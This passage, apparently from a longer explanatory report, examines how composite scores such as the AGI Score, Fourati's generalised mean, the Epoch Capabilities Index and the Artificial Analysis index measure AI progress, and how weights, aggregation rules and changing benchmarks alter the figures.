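Hendrycks and colleagues write that they are testing whether AI systems have the underlying abilities that people have. They object to "capability contortions", in which a model uses one strength to make up for a weakness. For example, a model with poor long-term memory can reread a huge amount of text each time, and a model with unreliable recall can search the internet. The researchers argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, and that search can't replace a memory of one's own experiences.

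Whether the score should withhold points for workarounds depends on how well they perform. A person who keeps a good diary can hold down a job despite a poor memory. If rereading notes let an AI system learn a job over several months as well as a new employee does, the zero for storage would be hard to defend, but it would be a useful warning if the system kept losing track of what it had learned.

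Psychologists also disagree about how well CHC theory describes people. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to two articles from 2019, *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom and *Deconstructing CHC* by John Wasserman, but they don't describe or answer their arguments. The dispute matters most for the total, because each broad ability gets ten points and a theory that divided abilities differently would produce different weights. It matters less for individual results, such as whether GPT-5 remembers a story from last week, because these don't depend on which broad ability they are filed under.

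### Whose abilities does 100% describe?

Thompson's complaint that the target is expert performance is partly right, because the pass marks come from different human standards. For speed, a model has to match the average well-educated adult. For science, it needs the top grade in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit. That grade often puts a candidate in about the top fifth. For full marks in induction, a model has to be in the top tenth of people.

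None of this requires the expertise of a practising physicist or historian, but someone with 100% would need all of it, along with calculus, a sense of rhythm and almost no mistaken beliefs about obscure facts. One point is for generating short videos, which people can't do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues publish no human score, so it is unclear what a typical graduate would get. A human score would show how far their target is above the adults it is meant to represent.

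Thompson also defends requiring a body by asking how a machine without one could deal with a new physical situation. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors", so their block-pattern puzzle uses a picture of the blocks and their pointing task needs only a virtual mouse.

Mental ability is hard to separate from the senses, though. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch but give ten points to hearing, and GPT-4 scored zero there because it couldn't take in sound. By their own reasoning, a system shouldn't lose points for lacking audio input if it loses none for lacking touch.

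Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that perform almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. That definition or Thompson's is more useful for someone who wants to know when robots will take over warehouse work.

### The profile and the total

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score could mislead. For example, a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They compare the mind to an engine, in which the weakest parts hold back the whole. They recommend publishing the ten individual scores alongside the total, and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

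The paper also lists some narrower limits. The sample questions are specific to English, and those about culture centre on the United States. The knowledge tests cover only some subjects. A grader in another country could replace the questions about American politics and popular songs, but that would make the scores harder to compare.

There also appears to be no published AGI Score for any model later than GPT-5. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati compared four other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but used 17 existing benchmarks instead of the ten abilities, so those results can't be added to the AGI Scores. Someone would have to grade the newer models to learn how many of GPT-5's missing 43 points they earn.

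## How much does the percentage depend on weights and averaging?

The ten marks that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 add up to 57%, but the same marks can also produce 90%, 44%, 24% or 0%, depending on how much weight each ability gets and on the aggregation rule, the formula that turns the ten marks into one number.

| How to combine the ten marks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, ordinary average (the AGI Score) | 27% | 57% |
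| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning only | 45% | 90% |
| 30% of the weight on memory storage, the rest shared equally | 21% | 44% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |
| The lowest mark | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, GPT-5 scores 36 of a possible 40 points. In the third, it averages 63% on the nine abilities other than memory storage. Those nine have 70% of the weight, so its score is 44%.

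GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten abilities, so no choice of weights or averaging method puts it below GPT-4. The scores are therefore good evidence that GPT-5 is the more capable model. They are much weaker evidence of how far GPT-5 is from AGI, which one would need to know to infer a date.

### Choosing the weights

The OECD's handbook says that weights are essentially value judgements, whichever method produces them. *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also warns that no single scheme suits every index.

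Most indices use equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to prioritise breadth. The OECD's handbook notes that equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and that it can hide a lack of knowledge about what matters. The weight each test receives also depends on how the designer groups the tests. In the AGI Score, hearing has five parts worth between one and four points each. Fourati calculates that GPT-5's hearing score would fall from 60% to 33% if the parts counted equally.

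Equal weights can also count the same thing twice. The OECD's handbook gives the example of an index of electronic business that included both the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website. The two had a correlation of 0.88, but a designer could still argue that they measured different things. In the AGI Score, a model that can't process images loses ten points for visual processing and another four for visual working memory. This is double counting if remembering an image isn't a separate ability from seeing it.

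An alternative is to have experts set the weights. In one common method, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the components, giving more to those that seem more important. According to the OECD's handbook, this works best with no more than 10 to 12 components. Experts could weight the ten abilities this way, but probably not all 47 of the parts that carry points in the AGI Score. They would also need to agree on what the index is for. An expert who wants an AI colleague might give memory more points than one who wants an AI mathematician.

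Statistical methods, such as factor analysis, calculate the weights from the data, but they can only use abilities on which systems differ. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so a method based on their differences would provide no basis for giving it any weight, even if it were the most important missing ability.

Another statistical method, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that produce its highest score. Applied to AI models with no limits on the weights, it would score GPT-5 at 100% by putting all the weight on mathematics, and GPT-4 at 80% by putting all the weight on general knowledge.

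A scorer could also weight abilities by economic value, for instance by how much employers pay for work that uses them. This assumes that prices reflect importance, and it makes scores change when prices do. If AI made translation almost free, the weight on translation would shrink, and a model that was good at it could lose points without getting any worse. Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a test of AGI because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can earn billions. They contrast their definition with one that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, under which AGI is an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

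*An Assessment of Weighting Methodologies for Composite Indicators* (2012) compared several sets of weights for the Index of Economic Well-being. It supported the index's original weights, but these were controversial, and it concluded that equal weights were the least objectionable. That is a reason to expect people to accept equal weights, but it isn't evidence that equal weights make an index more accurate.

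The weights in an average determine how much a gain in one ability offsets a loss in another. A model that lost all its ability to deduce and plan would lose three points on the AGI Score. It would regain all three by learning to generate images and videos, though few people would consider those abilities equally valuable.

### From the ordinary average to the geometric mean

In 2010, the United Nations changed how its Human Development Index combines a country's scores for health, education and income. It replaced the ordinary average of the three with their geometric mean, so a high score in one area makes up less for a low score in another.

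A country that scores 0.9 for health, 0.9 for education and 0.3 for income has an ordinary average of 0.70 and a geometric mean of 0.62. Raising either income or health by 0.1 adds 0.03 to the average, but the geometric mean rises by 0.06 for income and only 0.02 for health. The OECD's handbook, published two years before the change, says that geometric aggregation gives a country more incentive to work on its weakest areas.

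This is a sensible aim for an index that governments use to set priorities. Fourati similarly hopes that a stricter measure will steer AI research towards balanced systems. But a forecaster needs to know how much work is left, and a rule that creates good incentives may not measure that.

A single zero also makes the geometric mean zero. Countries rarely score close to zero on health, education or income, but GPT-4 has four zeros among its ten scores and GPT-5 has one.

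### Fourati's measure, step by step

Fourati avoids choosing between the ordinary average and the geometric mean by using a formula that includes both. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten marks on a scale from 0 to 1, the generalised mean is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much high marks can compensate for low ones, and the lower p is, the less they can. At p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 57%. At p = 0, the formula as written would require dividing by zero, but its limit is the geometric mean. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest of the ten marks.

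For p = 0.5, the score is the average of the marks' square roots, squared. GPT-5's marks are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their square roots are about 0.95, 1, 1, 0.84, 0.63, 0, 0.63, 0.63, 0.77 and 0.55, which add up to 7.00. The average is 0.70, and squaring it gives 49%.

GPT-5 scores 0% at p = 0 and at every negative exponent, however good its other nine marks are, because its mark for memory storage is zero. At p = 0, that zero makes the product of the marks zero. For negative exponents, the formula divides by each mark raised to a positive power, so as a mark approaches zero, the result of that division grows without limit and drives the mean to zero.

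Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down, then plots the mean for exponents from −1 to 1 and divides the area under the curve by 2, the width of the range. The result is the curve's average height, which is about 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. Fourati used the earlier version of GPT-5's marks, which totalled 58%. The corrected marks give about 23%.

Fourati picked the range from −1 to 1 as a compromise. The lowest mark alone would be a poor measure of progress because it stays the same while everything else improves. But the ordinary average can exceed 50% even when several abilities are weak and one is missing.

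But the range has a large effect on any system with a zero. GPT-5's curve averages about 45% between exponents 0 and 1, and about 1% between −1 and 0. If Fourati had used only the exponents from 0 to 1, GPT-5 would have scored 45% instead of 23%.

### How much rests on a single zero?

Almost all of the difference between Fourati's result for GPT-5 and the ordinary average comes from GPT-5's mark for memory storage. The table below shows the effect of changing that mark while keeping the other nine corrected marks the same.

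| Mark for memory storage | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, with no constant | 57.0% | 0% | 22% |
| 0, replaced by one millionth | 57.0% | 15% | 23% |
| 1% | 57.1% | 39% | 36% |
| 10% (one point on the AGI Score) | 58.0% | 49% | 48% |
| 30% | 60.0% | 54% | 54% |

The constant makes little difference to the final result as long as it is tiny. It matters much more at exponent 0, where Fourati reports 16% for GPT-5 but would get zero without the constant. It has a similar effect when Fourati applies the geometric mean to the parts of each ability. Because GPT-4 had full marks for common sense, science, social science and history but none for culture, its general knowledge score falls from 80% to 6%. That 6% is the fifth root of the constant, one millionth, so it reflects the choice of constant rather than GPT-4's knowledge.

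The first point for memory storage matters far more. It adds one point to the AGI Score but about 25 to Fourati's measure, where the next two points together add only about six. In a similar thought experiment, Fourati raises memory storage to 30% for a hypothetical GPT-6 and takes the large jump as a sign that fixing a critical weakness can transform a system. The jump is also a sign of how sensitive the measure is to one grading decision, since a grader who accepted ChatGPT's memory feature for a single point would double GPT-5's score on it.

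If memory storage is left out, GPT-5 scores 63% by the ordinary average and 58% by Fourati's measure, so the unevenness of its other nine abilities lowers its score by only about five points.

A low mark can also come from a hard test rather than a weak ability. Fourati applied the same method to 17 benchmarks and got 67% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, not far below its ordinary average of 72%. The same calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gives about 37%, against an ordinary average of 58%. GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5% on a test of understanding screenshots and 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of especially difficult contest problems. It scored 94% on another mathematics contest, AIME 2025, so it doesn't lack mathematical ability, but the 1% lowers a strict average almost as much as if it did.

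Fourati argues that the measure agrees with independent tests. It scores GPT-5 at 24%, close to the 10% to 18% that different versions of the model got on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and GPT-4 at 7%, close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support, because a model's benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are. GPT-5.1 scored 18% on ARC-AGI-2 and 88% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, so a critic could find a benchmark to match almost any total.

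### Does the weakest ability set the limit?

The case for a strict average starts from the idea that mental abilities depend on one another. Fourati cites evidence that people who are good at one tend to be good at others, and that limits on working memory and speed can hold back reasoning. But studies of how ordinary people vary can't show what happens when an ability is missing entirely. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953 but still scored above average on an IQ test. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics despite getting none for memory storage.

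The case also assumes that the weakest ability limits the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this when they compare the mind to an engine, although they use an ordinary average, which lets strong abilities offset weak ones. But an AI system has many jobs, unlike an engine, and they don't all need the same abilities. A model that can't remember last week can still solve an equation, but it might fail at managing a project. Molaison's memory loss left him unable to live independently, despite his good test scores.

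This supports a strict endpoint. An adult who couldn't remember yesterday wouldn't have the versatility that Hendrycks and colleagues require, so a system with the same problem shouldn't count as AGI. But the ordinary average already meets that condition, since it reaches 100% only when every mark is full. The dispute is about scores below 100%. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage, where it had none, would get 90% from the ordinary average and 38% from Fourati's measure. Agreeing on the endpoint doesn't settle which score is right, because they measure different things. The ordinary average gives the share of the listed abilities that the system has. Fourati's measure is meant to estimate how well the system would cope with work that needs them all, but nobody has shown that such a system would manage 38% of that work.

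"Compensation" can mean two things here. In an average, a high mathematics score offsets a zero for memory, even though mathematical ability can't replace memory. In practice, a model can sometimes make up for missing memory in another way, such as by rereading a long record of earlier conversations. The AGI Score allows the first kind of compensation and is meant to exclude the second. Fourati's objection to the first kind is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the second should count.

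Hendrycks and colleagues reject long contexts and search tools as substitutes for memory, but they suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights (here, the numbers a neural network learns in training). So they don't object to adding a part to the model, provided it does more than look things up.

Someone who favors testing with tools could reply that an employer cares whether the assistant remembers a client's preferences, not where it stores them. Testing without tools is better for studying the model's own abilities, and testing with them is better for predicting what it can do at work.

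Whether to give credit for tools could matter more than the averaging rule. If tools fully made up for GPT-5's poor memory storage and its invented answers, its AGI Score would rise 14 points to 71%, and its score on Fourati's measure would rise from 23% to about 65%. These are upper limits because real tools are imperfect. With full credit for tools, the two scores would be about six points apart, so most of the current gap comes from the decision to give GPT-5 nothing for memory.

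Newer systems may make the question less important. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* describes a Google Research method from October 2026 in which a model stores new information in a fast short-term memory, then moves it into its long-term parameters during a "sleep" phase. The model learned two rare languages in sequence and retained both. If the method works as described, it is much closer to the memory that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, and it might earn points without any argument about tools.

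Fourati also concedes that a system with a bottleneck in any essential ability can't be described as having achieved a given fraction of AGI. On that view, 24% measures how uneven GPT-5's abilities are and doesn't mean that GPT-5 is about a quarter of the way to AGI.

### Why are Thompson's figures so much higher?

Thompson gives 48% for GPT-4 and 88% for o3, the OpenAI model he considers comparable to GPT-5. These are 21 and 31 points above the AGI Scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati's figures are lower than the AGI Scores because they apply a different averaging rule to the same marks. Thompson's higher figures are harder to explain because he publishes no marks for separate abilities.

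Thompson's percentages also add up progress across systems rather than scoring single models. The total had already reached 42% before GPT-4 came out, and GPT-4 added six points. Similarly, o3 took the total from 84% to 88%, with the first 84 points credited to earlier systems, including robots. Hendrycks and colleagues score each model from zero, counting only what it can do.

Thompson's choice of components can't explain why his figures are higher. He requires AGI to have a body, which neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 has. If the AGI Score included physical skill as an eleventh, equally weighted ability and GPT-5 scored zero on it, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 52%, even further below Thompson's figures.

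Weights could explain it, since the four abilities in the second row of the first table give 45% for GPT-4 and 90% for GPT-5, each within three points of Thompson's figures. This fits with how often he awarded points for exam results, but he also awarded points for robots, and with only two numbers to match, the agreement could easily be accidental.

The endpoint could also explain it, because Thompson's median human is a lower standard than the AGI Score's highly proficient adult. If the median human scored 65 out of 100 on the rubric, GPT-5's 57 points would be 88% of the human score, the same as Thompson's figure. GPT-4's 27 points would be 42%, six points below his figure. Without a published human score, we can't check whether 65 is realistic.

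## How do measures that give no percentage of AGI work?

Researchers who don't give a percentage still have to combine test results or compare AI with people, but they don't have to say where AGI begins. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on a scale with no upper limit. The testing organisation Artificial Analysis averages scores from a set of benchmarks and replaces benchmarks as they become too easy. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the OECD compare AI with people one ability at a time and keep the results separate.

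### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Most models have been tested on only a few benchmarks, so a plain average would favour models tested on easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the ECI's method using 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Exam designers have the same problem when pupils sit different papers. They use item response theory, a family of statistical models that, according to Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory*, relate a trait nobody can observe directly, such as knowledge, to the answers people give. The method estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the same set of answers. Ho and colleagues treat each AI model as a pupil and each benchmark as a question. Their equation is

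expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one of them can probably do most of the others.

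Suppose two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, each have a slope of 1. An older model has scores on both, but a newer model has a score only on Hard.

| | Score on Easy | Score on Hard | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Newer model | Not tested | 50% | 3 |

Rearranging the equation gives C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)). The older model's 73% on Easy gives a difference of about 1, so if Easy's difficulty is 0, the model's capability is 1. Its 12% on Hard gives about −2, so Hard's difficulty is 3. The newer model scored 50% on Hard, so its capability is also 3. The equation predicts that the newer model, which never took Easy, would score 95% on it.

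The older model links the two benchmarks. A real example is GPT-5 mini, which scored 78% on a practice version of the AIME mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath at the same setting, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that FrontierMath is much harder. A single model could have unusual strengths, so the calculation uses all the scores at once. A computer adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results.

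The scores determine only how far apart the models and benchmarks are, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would multiplying them all by ten and dividing the slopes by ten. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense in language, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the older and newer models in the example were at 130 and 150, Easy's difficulty would be 120, Hard's would be 150 and both slopes would be 0.1, but every expected score would stay the same.

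Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes a fit to 59 benchmarks, up from 41 in June 2026, with published scores for 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that blind guessing counts as zero, and corrects for faulty questions. For example, the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its problems outside the hardest tier, so the best possible score was about 57%, and a raw score of 28.5% counts as 50%. If a model has several results on one benchmark, such as at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI uses the highest.

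### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The table shows some of the models that led the index when they came out.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
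| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

All but the last row use data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026. Epoch AI found that the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature had improved by 6 points a year. GPT-6 Astra came out two days after the data were collected and scored 167, which was close to the trend. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to Astra's release date, gives 165.3, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8.

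An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found a pace of about 15 points a year from April 2024. Ho and colleagues had also found that the pace nearly doubled at about that time. But when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations and then looking for other evidence.

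Small differences between models mean little. Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but their intervals overlap almost entirely. Past scores also change, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks. The earlier analysis put GPT-4 at 125.8 and OpenAI's o3-pro at 148.75. By September 2026, o3-pro's score had dropped to 147.51. These revisions are small compared with the 41 points between GPT-4 and Astra.

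The index doesn't cover models from before 2023 because too few results exist for them. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, the launch post on LessWrong, called this a mistake, because extending the series backwards with benchmarks that are now saturated would show whether the method will still work when today's benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI included older models in two earlier analyses but left them out of its September 2026 analysis so it could use the current index directly.

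Whether the rate of progress is steady depends on the units. *General capability*, a forum essay, argues that benchmark data may show only which model is better, not by how much. In the worked example, the two models are two units apart because a score of 12% is two units below a score of 50% on the S-shaped curve. A different curve would give a different distance, but the choice is limited because the same type of curve has to fit dozens of benchmarks of very different difficulty. The S-shaped curve fits fairly well, explaining 71% of the variation in scores on average for benchmarks with more than 25 results. Other curves might fit about as well, though, and some of them would bend the straight trend since 2024.

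### Why the ECI has no AGI point

Nothing in Epoch AI's method would support choosing a particular score, such as 180, as the start of AGI. The natural way to choose one would be to give people the same benchmarks and calculate their scores. This is difficult because, in the equation, a higher capability means a higher expected score on every benchmark, so a person who beats a model on one benchmark should beat it on all of them.

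*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, by outside researchers, reports that most people get nearly everything right on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions. Many models do the opposite. A single score for each person or model can't reproduce both results, so the researchers used four separate scales.

The same problem arises between models, but less severely. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so readers can see, for example, that a model scores 160 in mathematics but 155 overall.

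An ability that every model lacks has almost no effect on the ECI. GPT-5 loses ten points on the AGI Score because it scores zero for memory storage. But if Epoch AI added a memory benchmark on which every model scored zero, the ECI calculation would give that benchmark a very high difficulty and leave the models' scores roughly where they were. The index also can't measure abilities that its benchmarks don't cover. Most of the 59 benchmarks involve mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge or work on a computer, and none appears to use a physical robot, so the furniture assembly that Thompson is waiting for wouldn't raise a model's score.

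The choice of benchmarks effectively weights the ECI, although nobody sets the weights by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions, because they use each benchmark's average score. They use averages because results for individual questions often aren't available. Four of the 59 entries are versions or tiers of FrontierMath, although Epoch AI uses only the newer version's score for a model tested on both. Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

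The ECI has no endpoint, so Epoch AI doesn't have to define AGI and can keep measuring models after they pass any human standard. But the ECI doesn't measure how much progress remains before AGI. A forecaster who wants to use it to predict a date has to get the score that would count as AGI from another source.

### An average with changing contents

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average, so in form it is closer to the AGI Score than to the ECI. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* (version 5.0.1, November 2026) uses nine benchmarks and weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at 25% each. For example, a test of factual knowledge gets 10% for accuracy and another 5% for not making up answers.

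The scale runs from 0 to 100, but 100 doesn't represent human performance. The largest knowledge-work test, AA-Briefcase, has models complete tasks from projects that would take several weeks. Artificial Analysis gives each model an Elo rating, partly by comparing its work with other models' work. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 gives a quarter of the marks and 2,500 gives full marks. Artificial Analysis says it may change these reference points as models improve.

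GDPval-AA, another component that tests professional work, did have a human reference for a few months. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis set the test's scale so that human experts were at 1,000. In September it tied the scale to a DeepSeek model instead, and in October it dropped the test from the index.

Replacements like this are frequent. The version introduced in January 2026 had ten benchmarks. By November, Artificial Analysis had removed six of them and replaced the other four with new versions. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that in the January version, Artificial Analysis had also dropped three benchmarks that AI companies often cited in their marketing. It made the changes partly because of saturation and partly because it wanted more private questions and tasks closer to real work.

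These changes make the headline scores useless as a long series.

| Version | Date | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 51 |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 |

The January score is from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Artificial Analysis published the others in its announcements of versions 4.1, 4.1.1 and 4.3. Someone who plotted the scores would conclude that AI had improved by only two points in eight months, after losing ten points in the last month. Over roughly the same period, the leading ECI score rose from 155 to 167.

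The tests had become harder. Claude Opus 5 dropped from 63 on version 4.1.1 to 51 on version 4.3, and GPT-6 Astra dropped from 61 to 53. Astra therefore went from two points behind Opus 5 to two points ahead. One point of that lead came from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through a computer's command line that was new in version 4.3. Astra scored ten percentage points higher than Opus 5 on it.

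Statisticians can sometimes join two versions of an index by measuring the same things on both and correcting for the difference. Here the correction depends on the model, because Opus 5 lost 12 points between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3 while Astra lost 8. A score of 53 on the new version could therefore correspond to 65 or 61 on the old one. Retesting old models on the new version is the safer way to build a long series, but it costs money, and companies sometimes withdraw old models. Models far apart on the old tests may also all score close to zero on the new ones.

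The ECI is less distorted by a change of benchmarks than an ordinary average is, as the worked example shows. Averaging Easy and Hard, with the predicted 95% for the untested result, gives the older model 43% and the newer one 73%. If a much harder benchmark replaces Easy, and the models score 2% and 12% on it, their averages fall to 7% and 31%. The ECI's method would give the new benchmark a difficulty of 170 and leave the models at 130 and 150.

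Artificial Analysis makes no claim about AGI, so it can change the tests in its index whenever they stop being useful. Hendrycks and colleagues couldn't change their tests without changing what 100% means. The index helps someone choose a model this month, but a forecaster would first need to rebuild its history using the same tests throughout.

### A profile measured against people

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind make human performance their unit of measurement. They divide cognition into ten faculties.

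| Faculty | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions, including movement |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and noticing changes |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience or instruction |
| Memory | Keeping facts, events, skills and intentions, and forgetting outdated information |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
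| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular subjects |
| Social cognition | Understanding social situations and responding well |

Burnell and colleagues' list includes control of a body or robot, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out of the AGI Score. It also lists attention, learning and metacognition separately, while the AGI Score has no separate component for any of them. Hendrycks and colleagues award three points for generating images and video, but Burnell and colleagues mention direct image generation as an ability that AI has and people don't.

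In this procedure, researchers first test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. They use private questions and have an outside party check both the tasks and the results. They then give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms in each faculty. A system that outperforms 700 out of 1,000 people in reasoning and 40 in learning would be at the 70th percentile for reasoning and the 4th for learning.

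A percentile measures how a system ranks against a sample of people, though it can look like a progress percentage. If people's scores follow a bell curve, going from the 89th percentile to the 99th takes more than four times as much improvement in score as going from the 50th to the 60th. Once a system beats everyone in the sample, its percentile can't rise further.

Keeping the ten results separate prevents a strength in reasoning from hiding a weakness in learning. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. But they still need a single score for each faculty. Memory, for example, covers both knowing history and remembering to buy milk, and someone has to decide how much each counts. The two methods they suggest, simply combining the task results or using item response theory, both leave that problem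 in place.

Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools when they test memory. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including any built-in tools, so their tests would probably include ChatGPT's memory feature. They argue that the core model is hard to isolate because companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and that results for the model alone wouldn't represent the product people use. They accept that internet search could confuse the results of a memory test, and they require at least that people in the comparison group get the same tools as the system.

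The framework had no results from real systems when it came out. Its three sample profiles describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues were still working with academics on the missing tests. They also say that researchers have yet to show how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

A full set of profiles would show what a system lacks, which neither the ECI nor a single percentage can do. But profiles often couldn't be used to rank two systems. If one is better at learning and the other at social cognition, someone has to decide which matters more before calling either closer to AGI. A chart of progress over time would also need ten lines, which might not all move together.

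### Levels instead of points

A level-based scale sorts systems into a few broad grades. One example is the Levels of AGI framework, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 and which Burnell and colleagues built on. The framework rates a system by how well it performs and, separately, by whether its abilities are narrow or general.

| Level | Standard of performance |
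|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A chess program can be superhuman but narrow, while Morris and colleagues classed the 2023 ChatGPT as general but only emerging. They thought competent general AI was closest to what many people had meant by AGI. To qualify, a system has to be competent at most cognitive tasks. A system with no long-term memory might still qualify if it did well enough on other tasks, but it would fail a standard that required beating the median person in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties.

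The OECD's AI capability indicators, published in 2025, combine levels with a profile. They have nine scales, each with five levels, and the top level matches human ability. Six scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition, and knowledge and memory. The other three cover vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence, so physical skill counts for much more here than in the ECI. The first ratings, for systems up to late 2024, were level 2 or 3 on every scale.

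A rating is easier to understand than an ECI of 150 because each level is described in words. It is also less likely to change when the tests change slightly, unless the system is close to a boundary between levels. But the steps between levels may be unequal, like the gaps between finishers in a race, so averaging the OECD's nine ratings wouldn't give a percentage of human ability.

Levels also don't show progress between boundaries. On Morris and colleagues' scale, a general system that improved from the 51st to the 89th percentile of skilled adults would still be at level 2.

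## Do composite scores track real gains in capability?

Composite scores are a fairly good guide to which of two AI models is more capable. They are a much less reliable guide to how much more capable it is, and there is little evidence that any of them measures the distance to AGI.

These are three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about the score | Evidence that would support it |
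|---|---|
| It ranks models correctly | Tests outside the score put the models in the same order |
| It measures how much better one model is | The size of a gain in the score predicts how much more the model can do on other tasks, including paid work |
| It measures the distance to AGI | The score covers everything AGI needs, and past gains predicted when missing abilities would arrive |

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks and indices built from them. The statistical checks used on these don't work for the AGI Score, because only two models have published results, or for Thompson's countdown, because it doesn't score models separately.

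### Models that do well on one test usually do well on others

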